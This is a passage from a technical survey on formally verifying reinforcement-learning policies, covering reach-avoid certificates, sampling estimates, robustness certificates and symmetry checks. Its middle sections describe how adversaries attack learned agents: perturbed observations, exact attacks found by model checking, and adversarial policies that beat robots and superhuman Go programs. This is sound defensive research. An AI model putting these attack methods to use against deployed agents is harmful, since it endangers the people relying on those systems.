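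The first version of whiRL showed that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate when conditions are excellent. Version 2.0 uses a binary search to find an upper limit on that reduction. Because the limit applies to each decision, it holds for a run of any length.

DeepRM schedules jobs on a computer cluster. The first version of whiRL found cases where no resources were free and DeepRM still didn't favour waiting. Amir and colleagues proved that whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM gives a higher probability to scheduling the second job than to waiting, however busy the cluster is.

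The DeepRM proof compares two probabilities, but it doesn't bound how often the agent waits. The Aurora proofs treat the network's output as the action. If the agent instead draws its action from a normal distribution around that output, it can still lower its rate when the output is positive.

### Why a softmax policy rarely has a useful invariant

A softmax policy gives every available action some probability, so a region is invariant only if no action can leave it. Such a region would be just as invariant for an untrained network. Most control tasks have no such region. For example, a pole falls if the agent keeps pushing it the same way, and a car that keeps accelerating hits the one in front.

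Removing the dangerous actions before the softmax can make an invariant possible if every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the agent inside. This doesn't help the doorway robots, which can't get through without the action that risks a collision. Their guarantee has to allow some risk and rely on the encounter ending.

### A function that falls on average

*Reach-avoid* problems ask for the probability that an agent reaches a goal without failing first. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced a way to bound this probability with no time limit, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V that assigns each state a number, which one can think of as a measure of danger. To prove that the agent succeeds with probability at least ρ, V must never be negative and must satisfy three conditions:

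- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every failure state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value after the next step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The proof is short. Write c for 1/(1 − ρ), and stop the run at the first time T when the agent reaches the goal or V reaches c. Since V falls by at least ε per step on average until then,

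E[V at time T] ≤ 1 − ε·E[T].

The left side can't be negative, so E[T] is at most 1/ε and the run stops with probability 1. The left side is also at least c times the probability that V reaches c, so that probability is at most 1/c = 1 − ρ. The agent can't fail without V reaching c, so it reaches the goal safely with probability at least ρ.

For example, a robot moves along a line with its goal at position 0 and a cliff at position 5. It starts at position 1. Each step takes it one position towards the goal with probability 0.8 and one towards the cliff with probability 0.2. The function V(x) = x falls by 0.6 per step on average. It is 1 at the start and 5 at the cliff, so the chance of falling off is at most 1/5.

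The function V(x) = 3^(x−1) gives a much better bound. Its expected value after a step is

(0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3)·V(x) ≈ 0.87·V(x),

so it also falls on average. It is 1 at the start and 81 at the cliff, which bounds the risk by 1/81, or about 1.2%. The exact risk is about 0.3%. A poor choice of V therefore gives a weak bound, and failing to find a good one doesn't show that the agent is unsafe.

The robot might move the wrong way because its wheels slip or because its policy sometimes chooses the wrong direction. The calculation is the same, since the proof uses only the average over next states. But Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, consider deterministic policies, and all the randomness is in the environment. For a softmax policy, the verifier would also have to average over the actions:

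Σ_a π(x)(a) · E[V(next state after action a)].

It would then need bounds on the action probabilities across whole regions of states, like those that Bacci and Parker compute.

The guarantee holds only until the agent reaches its goal. An agent that fails on one trip in a million has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent trips.

### Training and checking the function

For complicated systems, V can be a neural network. Badings and colleagues train it in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts V to satisfy the three conditions at sampled states. The verifier then divides the state space into small cells and checks the conditions in each. If V breaks a condition at the centre of a cell, the verifier sends that state back to the learner as a counterexample. If the check fails only because the cell is too large, the verifier splits the cell. The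 learner may also change the policy, so the final proof applies to the adjusted policy, not necessarily the original.

At the centre of each cell, V must fall by more than τK, where τ measures the size of the cell and K limits how quickly the expected next value of V can change between nearby states. This margin extends the result from the centre to the whole cell. High success probabilities require a steep V, which has a large K and therefore needs very small cells. For a success probability of ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at a failure state.

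The solution is to train the logarithm of V instead. This function, W, must be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/(1 − ρ)) in failure states, which is only 13.8 for the same ρ. The third condition becomes

ln E[e^(W(next state))] ≤ W(current state) − ε.

For the robot near the cliff, W is the straight line (x − 1)·ln 3, which rises by 1.1 per position, while the original V rises by 54 between positions 4 and 5 alone. For a given function, the logarithmic form of the third condition is harder to satisfy than the ordinary one, but the smaller range of values more than makes up for this. The paper's word "easier" is evidently a slip. In one example with ρ = 0.9999, the cells can be over 60 times wider in each dimension.

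Badings and colleagues also compute tighter values of K. The usual method multiplies together the bounds for each layer of a network, which ignores how the layers interact. For a small example network, the usual method gives 10, while theirs gives the exact value, 4.

They tested each improvement separately. The table gives average times in seconds for a pendulum, not counting the policy's initial training. A dash means that at least three of ten attempts exceeded 30 minutes.

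| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 721 | – | – | – |
| Tighter K only | 108 | 191 | – | – |
| Logarithm only | 226 | 229 | 216 | 218 |
| Both | 77 | 71 | 85 | 137 |

The logarithm makes the high probabilities provable, and the tighter K mainly saves time. With both, the method reached 99.9999% on all four tasks with two state variables and on one of the two tasks with three. It reached 99.99% on the other three-variable task. With four variables, only five of ten attempts succeeded at 99.99%, within 90 minutes each. The number of cells grows quickly with each added variable, so the method is better at extending the time covered than at handling systems with many variables.

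*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that change continuously in time. It also trains the policy and V together, and it bounds the probability of success by 1 − 1/β, where β corresponds to 1/(1 − ρ).

### Properties of endless runs

Some tasks have no final goal. A delivery robot, for example, may need to keep returning to its charger without getting stuck. Linear temporal logic can express such requirements by combining operators like "always" and "eventually". "Always eventually at the charger" means that the robot returns infinitely often.

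*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* extends methods for checking these formulas from ordinary MDPs to interval ones. The problem's difficulty depends on whether the intervals include zero. Suppose a robot finds its charger with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2 on each lap of a building. It will eventually find the charger with probability 1, because its chance on each lap is at least 0.001. If the interval is 0 to 0.2, the true probability could be zero, so there is no guarantee that the robot ever finds the charger.

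The paper calls a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the worst-case probabilities can't remove any possible transition. The verifier can therefore treat the model as an ordinary MDP when finding the states from which success is certain or impossible. It then only has to calculate the probability of reaching the states where success is certain. In an unstable model, the verifier has to solve a game against an opponent who can set some transition probabilities to zero.

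The tests used stable models of a drone and a space shuttle. The drone models had up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions, and the shuttle models had up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. One algorithm approximates the guaranteed probability from below. The other is exact in principle, although rounding errors affect when it stops. Both took longer on formulas that combined several requirements.

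These experiments compute a policy for a finite model and don't check a trained neural network, but the idea could apply to softmax policies. Bacci and Parker's lower bounds on action probabilities are always above zero, so the intervals they build from a network meet the stability condition. A verifier for a fixed network would have to assume the worst about where the agent is within each abstract state, whereas the published algorithms choose actions in the agent's favour.

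If an agent has a constant risk of failing at every step, the probability that it "never fails" is zero, even when that requirement is written in temporal logic. A requirement such as "eventually reaches the charger or fails" can still have probability 1.

### What a high-confidence estimate promises

Sampling can give answers for policies that are too complicated for these proofs. An estimate typically comes with an error margin ε and a confidence level 1 − δ:

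Pr(|estimate − true value| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The confidence level describes the sampling procedure. With δ = 0.01, up to one in a hundred repetitions of the procedure may give an estimate that misses the true value by more than ε.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use sampling to verify policies with memory. A recurrent network stores a summary of past observations in a list of numbers called its hidden state, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of the possible hidden states would make the agent choose a forbidden action in a given situation.

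Most combinations of numbers could never arise as a hidden state in a real run. RNN-ProVe therefore records which hidden states occur in which situations during training, and uses these records to train a classifier that recognises feasible ones. It then draws random hidden states, discards those that the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest lead to the forbidden action. With N accepted samples, the sampling error is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

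N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The experiments included a robot that has to avoid obstacles on a grid. The table compares RNN-ProVe with two other methods. One samples without the classifier, and the other is slower and calculates the share without sampling. RNN-ProVe and the first of these methods each use a million random hidden states. The margins for RNN-ProVe have a stated confidence of 99%.

| Grid | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Slower method |
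|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 1.43% (216 s) |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01% (1,051 s) |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 | No result in 45 minutes |

The sampling took less than 0.03 seconds in every case. On the largest grid, however, the margin allows a true rate anywhere from 0 to 3.4%, so the result doesn't establish that the rate is below 1%. For a task in which two agents have to push a box together, the method estimated violation rates of 1.18% and 1.73% on two sizes of grid, again with margins larger than the estimates.

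The stated margins also depend on a questionable step in the proof. Marzari and Marchesini add the classifier's error rate to the margin, which assumes that a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time can change the result by at most one percentage point. But if only 1% of the random hidden states are feasible and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about half of the accepted states are infeasible, and the estimate could be far off. On the 4 × 4 grid, the slower method gave 1.44% with an exact test of feasibility, which suggests that the classifier worked well there. On the 8 × 8 grid, the slower method used the same classifier, so the agreement between the two results doesn't test the classifier's accuracy.

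Like Corsi and colleagues' violation rate, even an accurate estimate of this kind doesn't measure the risk of a collision per run, because it weights all feasible hidden states equally, regardless of how often each occurs.

Sampling also takes much more computation when violations are rare. By the formula above, an error margin of one in a million at 99% confidence needs about 2.6 trillion accepted samples. Test runs without failures can rule out a failure rate of that size with far fewer samples, as calculated earlier, but only on average over the starts that the tester samples. For the pendulum, Badings and colleagues took about two minutes to prove that the failure probability is at most one in a million from every permitted start, but they needed the pendulum's equations of motion and a policy that the learner could change.

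## What can be guaranteed against an attacker or an opponent?

The last two sections covered dangers that arise by chance, from the policy's own random choices, faulty hardware or a noisy environment. An adversary chooses deliberately, so a guarantee against one has to hold for the worst choice it can make.

Suppose a policy π, with expected return V, drives a car behind another car. One adversary can shift each distance sensor reading by up to half a metre. A second can reduce the braking force to as little as 80% of normal. A third drives the car in front. Each adversary poses a different worst-case problem for π.

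| What the adversary controls | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Observations: it shows the policy ν(s), from a permitted set B(s), in place of the true state s | min over ν of V(π with ν) |
| Dynamics: it picks the transition probabilities P from a permitted set | min over P of V(π, P) |
| Another agent: it picks that agent's strategy σ | min over σ of V(π, σ) |

For a safety property, the highest failure probability replaces the lowest return.

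Because the policy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left, so it faces an ordinary single-agent problem. For example, an attacker who shows the policy ŝ when the true state is s moves the system to s′ with probability

Σ_a π(ŝ)(a) · P(s, a, s′).

The attacker's problem is an MDP whose actions are the false observations. Standard algorithms solve it exactly if it is finite and small, but it is usually infinite or too large, which is why most of the methods below exist.

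The dynamics problem has the most direct solution, which is robust value iteration. This method, used earlier to bound the failure probability in interval models, assumes the worst permitted probabilities at every step. In the earlier example of a tipping pole, the policy pushed the wrong way with probability 0.1, and a steady pole fell within six steps with probability 0.046. If a loose motor lets an adversary set the chance of a wrong push anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, the probability of falling can reach 0.098, which exceeds the limit of 0.05 that the policy met before. When the unknown quantity is actually constant, such as the friction of a floor, letting it change at every step still gives a valid bound, but the bound may be too pessimistic.

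### Choosing the action with the best worst case

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes CARRL, an early defence against false observations. CARRL works on a trained deep Q-network, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest estimated value at the observed state. CARRL assumes the true state is somewhere within ε of the observed one, computes a lower bound on each action's estimated value over that region, and takes the action with the highest bound.

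The bounds have to be fast, because the agent needs them at every decision. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, CARRL encloses its output between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Unlike plain intervals, these lines preserve how neurons depend on the same input. For the toy pendulum policy in the first section, they give the exact minimum of −0.4 for the "do nothing" logit, where interval arithmetic gave −0.7. On CartPole, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 without them.

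Suppose a robot sees a pedestrian ahead, and the network and its bounds give these values.

| Action | Value at the observed position | Bounds over all positions within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.90 | −0.20 to 0.95 |
| Turn | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.80 |

The ordinary agent goes straight. CARRL turns, because turning is worth at least 0.50 wherever the pedestrian is. It also certifies a limit on how much the agent can lose by turning. No action can be worth more than 0.95 in the true state, so the agent loses at most 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 compared with the best action. CARRL can calculate this limit without knowing the true state or which action is best there.

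The certificate assumes that the network's values are correct, which training doesn't guarantee. It also covers only one decision, because Q(s, a) is calculated as if every later action were optimal, but a real attack continues. If each decision loses at most Δ, the whole run can lose up to Δ/(1 − γ), which is 100Δ when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A loss of 0.45 per decision would then allow a total loss of 45 in a task where the highest possible return is 1.

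In the experiments, an attack of size 0.075 on every input cut the average CartPole reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. This result somewhat overstates the protection, because the attack targeted the original network's choices, and an attacker who knew about CARRL might do more damage.

A larger ε covers stronger attacks but makes the agent overcautious. In a simulation with pedestrians, the robot stayed farther from them as ε grew, and at ε = 2 it ran away and never reached its goal. In Pong, where the attacker moved the image of the ball by up to seven pixels, the reward peaked when ε roughly matched the size of the attack.

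Everett and colleagues also suggest a version for softmax policies that replaces each logit with its lower bound before sampling an action. The certificate doesn't apply to this version, because logits only rank actions and don't estimate return.

### Smoothing the decision with noise

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes many copies of the observation, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, averages the network's value for each action over the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. A small change to the observation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the averages can't change quickly, even if the network's own values do.

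Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. The action stays the same as long as the attacker changes the observation by less than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length. The formula holds because, under Gaussian noise, a change of size r can shift Φ⁻¹(q) by at most r/σ. In the worst case q₁ falls and q₂ rises, and they become equal when Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂) have each moved half the original distance between them.

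With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.029. At that distance both averages could be 0.71. In an 84-by-84-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, the attacker could change one pixel by 0.029 or every pixel by 0.00035, which is less than a tenth of a grey level.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. It increases σ in the formula, but it also makes the actions harder to tell apart, which brings q₁ and q₂ closer together. In the road-crossing game Freeway, σ could be as high as 1, while in Pong most policies needed a σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

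Wu and colleagues estimate the network's range of values from sample states and clip any output outside that range, so the formula holds for the clipped policy even if the estimated range is too narrow. The averages also come from samples, so each radius holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

### From one decision to a whole episode

If the environment is deterministic and the attack at each step is smaller than the smallest radius along a run, no action changes and the return stays the same. For example, if the radii along a run are 0.029, 0.05 and 0.004, the guarantee covers only attacks smaller than 0.004. A run from a different starting state needs its own calculation.

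For larger attacks, CROP computes which actions the attacker could cause at each state and follows all of them, producing a tree of possible runs. The lowest return in the tree is a guaranteed minimum. The tree can double in size with every step at which two actions are possible, and the method requires a deterministic environment.

Another version adds fresh noise once per step and acts on the noisy observation directly, which makes the policy probabilistic. If each step's attack has size at most ε over H steps, the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without it, where

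p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack. With 2,500 steps, p′ is about 1 in 3.5 million, so a tester would need millions of runs to estimate the bound.

Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods. On Freeway, the method that trained explicitly against worst-case changes had the largest radii. On Pong, the tree search gave a useful guarantee only for small attacks. The radii there rose and fell as the ball moved back and forth. Some policies performed equally well under actual attacks but had very different guarantees, so performance under a particular attack was a poor indication of what could be proved.

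### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also certifies the return of a policy that acts on noisy observations, and trains the policy to make the certified radius as large as possible. Suppose that returns are never negative and that a run without an attack has a return of at least r with probability at least P. The expected return under attack then stays above a target ξ if the combined size of all the changes during the run is at most

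σ · (Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r)).

For example, if 99% of runs earn at least 150, the target is 100 and σ is 0.1, the attacker's budget for the whole run is 0.19. The proof uses the same property of Gaussian noise. An attack of this size cannot lower the probability of earning at least 150 from 0.99 to below 0.667, and 0.667 × 150 ≈ 100. An attacker who spreads the budget evenly can use 0.019 per step over 100 steps but only 0.0019 over 10,000.

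A policy can have a high expected return and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore certifies lower bounds on expected utility, which can give bad outcomes extra weight. For example, a risk-averse utility ranks a certain return of 10 above an even chance of 0 or 20, although both average 10. Risk-averse training generally produced policies with higher guarantees than ordinary training, especially against large attacks. More risk aversion wasn't always better, so the designer still has to tune it.

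Smoothing can reduce performance too much to justify the protection it gives. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested it on agents that must reach their goals without colliding. With σ = 0.1, every smoothed policy's success rate fell to about 65% even without an attack. The study therefore recommends using the policies without smoothing and treating the certified radius only as a check on how smooth they are. That may be the right engineering choice, but the agents then run without a certificate, because the proof covers only the smoothed policy.

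*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier finding that an optimal robust policy may not exist under observation attacks. For example, an attacker might be able to make two states look like each other when only action A earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and only action B does in state 2. Always choosing A is then best from state 1 and worst from state 2, and always choosing B is the reverse. No policy is best from both, so the designer has to decide which starting states matter more.

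### Attacks found by model checking

For a finite environment, a model checker can find the most damaging attack instead of only bounding its effect. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can change one feature of the observation by a whole number up to ε. At each state, the method computes the policy's action for every observation the attacker could produce. These actions become the attacker's choices in an MDP. The model checker Storm then calculates the highest probability of the targeted failure, along with the attack to use in each state.

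The table shows how much this exact attack and two gradient attacks raised the probability of a bad outcome. The gradient attacks use the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which a change most affects the output. One changes the same single feature as the exact attack, and the other changes the whole observation.

| Outcome | Feature attacked | Exact attack | Gradient, one feature | Gradient, all features |
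|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel level, by up to 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi keeps driving with a passenger and never finishes the job | "Done" signal, by up to 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Obstacle's position, by up to 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | Non-renewable power, by up to 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Bankruptcy | Selling price, by up to 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

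A tester who tried only the last attack would conclude that the taxi never runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard, but under the exact attack it is certain to do so. In two rows, the attack on all features does slightly better than the exact attack, because the exact attack may change only one feature. The exact figures are therefore worst cases only for an attacker who can change that feature and no others.

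The paper lists the probabilities without an attack as 0.1 for a collision and 0.2 for a blackout. But it reports probabilities of 0.87 and 0.97 under attack and increases of 0.86 and 0.95, which imply 0.01 and 0.02 without an attack, so the listed values are probably missing a digit.

Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi policy against the one-feature gradient attack on the "done" signal. The attack's effect fell from 0.19 to 0, but attacks on each of the other features now succeeded with probability 1.

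All of these policies are deterministic. For a softmax policy, the attacker would choose a reading and the policy would then sample an action, as in the formula at the start of this section. The model checker could also solve the resulting MDP if it fits in memory.

### The best response to a fixed policy

A best response is a strategy that earns an opponent the most against a fixed policy. The policy's exploitability is how far a best response lowers the policy's payoff below the value of the game.

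If a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. Suppose the agent plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each.

| Opponent plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The opponent's best response is to play paper every time, and the policy's exploitability is 0.1. Mixing moves wouldn't help the opponent, since a mixture earns an average of the individual moves' payoffs.

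In a larger game, the opponent has to plan over many steps, and solving its single-agent problem exactly gives the worst case. When the game is too large for that, a tester can train an opponent with reinforcement learning, as Littman did with his soccer challengers. A trained opponent may not be the best one. In the example above, training might stop at an opponent that plays rock and paper equally often and earns 0.05. The tester would then know that the exploitability is at least 0.05, but couldn't rule out a higher value such as 0.1.

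A strong trained opponent can therefore refute a claim that a policy is safe, but a weak one can't confirm it.

### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries against simulated robots that already played well. These robots, called victims, had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of an opponent that is also learning. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps against a victim whose policy was fixed. It could observe the victim's actions but had no access to the network's weights.

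In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An adversary playing the blocker learned to fall over and lie in a contorted position. It never stood up, and the runner often fell without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" runner that always saw the blocker in a typical starting position. They also retrained a runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker.

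| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Original adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained | 57% | about 10% |

When the runner's view of the blocker is masked, the runner does worse against a normal blocker but becomes almost immune to the adversary. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins through what the runner sees rather than by blocking it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

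Retraining protected the runner only against the adversary it was retrained against. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had, though it had to change its method and trip the runner by lying in its way. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a sign that many rounds of retraining might eventually work, but one round is little evidence for that.

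The attack's success varied with the victim. In a sumo match, where a player who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, less often than a normal opponent did. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of the victim's inputs. A humanoid adversary controls 24 numbers describing its joints, compared with 15 for a four-legged one. But the comparison covers only two kinds of body, which also differ in how easily they fall.

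The certificates for observations also don't cover these opponents. CARRL and CROP cover small changes to the true state, but these opponents produce accurate observations that differ from normal ones by far more than any certified radius. Everett and colleagues tested CARRL against an agent that steers into the robot, treating that agent's position as uncertain. The robot collided less often because it kept its distance, but the certificate doesn't apply to this use.

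### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The earlier result might only show that the simulated robots weren't good enough. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) repeated the experiment on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and with enough search it plays better than any human.

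Training the adversaries took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs. The adversaries also beat other Go programs they had never trained against, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

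The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. A ranking based on ordinary matches would put the adversaries near the bottom, so nobody would think to test KataGo against them.

Defending KataGo has proved difficult. The same study found that the weakness remained after KataGo trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions that resemble the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

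The results in Go show that neither superhuman play nor surviving known attacks is good evidence of low exploitability. Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and self-play is itself training against an opponent. The results don't show that every learned policy has an exploitable weakness.

### Solving games that contain neural networks

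Proving a bound against every opponent means solving a game, at least from the opponent's side. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) does this for a kind of two-player game in which one agent observes the environment through a neural network. The environment has continuous states, and the network sorts them into finitely many categories, called percepts. For example, a car's network might classify a pedestrian as "waiting" or "about to cross", and the car would then choose its speed based only on that category.

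This setting assumes that the other agent sees the exact state. Real opponents usually know less, but extra information can't make an optimal opponent weaker, so any return the first agent can guarantee against this opponent also holds against a less informed one.

The method first works backwards through the network to find the set of states that produce each percept. For a ReLU network, a finite list of polyhedra describes each set exactly. The first agent doesn't know where in the set the true state lies, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over states. It updates this belief after each percept and uses it to choose actions. Yan and colleagues represent beliefs either with polyhedra or with a finite collection of sample states.

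*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) uses the same model to choose actions during play. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and narrows the gap between them.

The examples are still small, a vehicle that meets a pedestrian and a game of pursuit and evasion. The model allows only two players with directly opposed goals, and finitely many actions and percepts. The number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and a belief is much larger than a single state. These methods also compute a new strategy for an agent that perceives through a neural network, whereas a verifier of deep reinforcement learning has to check a strategy that is itself a network.

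Verifying agents that face strategic opponents remains an open problem. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues formally define verification for teams of cooperating agents but not for agents with opponents. They write that strategic opponents fundamentally change both what a guarantee means and how hard it is to compute.

### Does randomness protect the agent?

Choosing moves at random can help against an opponent who moves at the same time, as in matching pennies, but only with the right probabilities. The victim policies in Gleave and colleagues' experiments were probabilistic and still lost. In Go, players take turns and no information is hidden, so a perfect player wouldn't need randomness. KataGo loses to adversarial opponents because it misjudges certain positions, and making its moves less predictable wouldn't correct those misjudgments.

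It matters a great deal whether the opponent sees the drawn action before moving. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees it wins every round, whatever the agent's probabilities. Write u(a, b) for the agent's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays b. The two worst cases are

Σ_a π(a) · min_b u(a, b) if the opponent sees the draw,

min_b Σ_a π(a) · u(a, b) if it doesn't.

The first formula, which assumes the opponent sees the policy's random draw, never gives a higher value than the second, which assumes it doesn't. For the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the values are −1 and −0.1. If it is unclear what the opponent sees, the first formula still gives a valid but possibly useless bound. The second gives a false guarantee if the opponent can see the draw or predict the random number generator. In the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the adversary chose its action without seeing the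 victim's current draw.

When an adversary controls the dynamics, what can be guaranteed depends on how the designer specifies the adversary's limits. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors, and its chance of slipping is 0.1 in a dry corridor and 0.3 in an oily one. If the adversary can oil only one corridor and must do so before the robot draws its action, choosing a corridor by coin flip reduces the robot's worst-case risk from 0.3 to 0.2. If each corridor has its own separate interval from 0.1 to 0.3, the adversary can make both oily, and the risk is 0.3 whatever the robot does. Randomizing therefore doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee in models with a separate interval for each action.

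Randomness can also help against false observations. In the example with two confusable states, every deterministic policy earns nothing in at least one of them, while a coin flip earns 0.5 on average in each. Adding noise to the observation works more generally. With noise of σ = 0.1, an attack of size 0.01 can change the action distribution by at most 0.04 in total variation distance. Over six steps, the earlier argument about shared random draws limits the increase in failure probability to 0.22, and analyzing all six noise terms together lowers this bound to about 0.10.

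Knowing the random draw helps this attacker less than it helps an opponent. Suppose false readings can move the probability of a wrong push anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy pushes the wrong way whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. The attacker's best choice is the reading that gives 0.6, whether or not it knows the number. But over several steps, knowing the later numbers in advance would let it steer the agent towards states where the next draw does the most harm.

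## How is a symmetry requirement checked, and when does symmetry shorten a proof?

Suppose a verifier proves that a pole leaning left falls within six steps with probability at most 0.05. If the whole system, including the policy, is mirror-symmetric, the same bound holds for a pole leaning right without further computation. But a network trained in the ordinary way is rarely exactly symmetric, so someone must check that the network has the symmetry, or build it in, before the verifier can use it.

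### Joining two copies of the network

Equivariance, π(g·s)(g·a) = π(s)(a), compares the network's outputs at two inputs, but most verifiers take one network with one input. A product network solves this by combining two copies of the policy with identical weights, one receiving s and the other g·s. A final layer subtracts matched outputs, so for the pendulum it compares "push left" at s with "push right" at g·s. The verifier then searches for the state s with the largest difference. If that difference is zero, the policy is equivariant; otherwise, the state is a counterexample.

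For example, an agent at position x on a line can push left or right. Let z(x) be its logit for pushing right minus its logit for pushing left:

z(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(−x) + 0.05.

Mirroring turns x into −x and swaps the two pushes, so equivariance requires z(−x) = −z(x), or z(x) + z(−x) = 0. When x is positive, one term is x + 0.05 and the other is −0.9x + 0.05, so they sum to 0.1x + 0.1. Negative x gives the same sum with |x| in place of x. The sum is never zero, so the policy breaks the symmetry everywhere.

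| x | z(x) | z(−x) | Probability of right at x | Probability of left at −x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.85 | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 3.05 | −2.65 | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.021 |

The logit error is twice as large at x = 3 as at x = 1, but the probability gap is only about half as large, because softmax flattens out when one action is already very likely. The probability gap is therefore not necessarily largest where the logit error is largest.

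A bound on the logit error also limits the probability gap. The probability of pushing right is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit, and the slope of this function never exceeds 1/4. For x between −1 and 1, the logit error is at most 0.2, so the probability gap is at most 0.2/4 = 0.05. The true maximum gap is 0.040.

A similar limit holds for any number of actions. If no two matched logits differ by more than δ, the total variation distance between the matched distributions is at most δ/2. The odds of choosing from any group of actions are a ratio of two sums of exponentials, and each sum changes by a factor of at most e^δ. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by at most 2δ, and the group's probability changes by at most a quarter of that, or δ/2. Total variation distance is the largest such change in probability over all groups. A solver that handles only linear constraints and ReLU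 can thus prove a limit on the probability gap without computing a softmax.

### What the check costs

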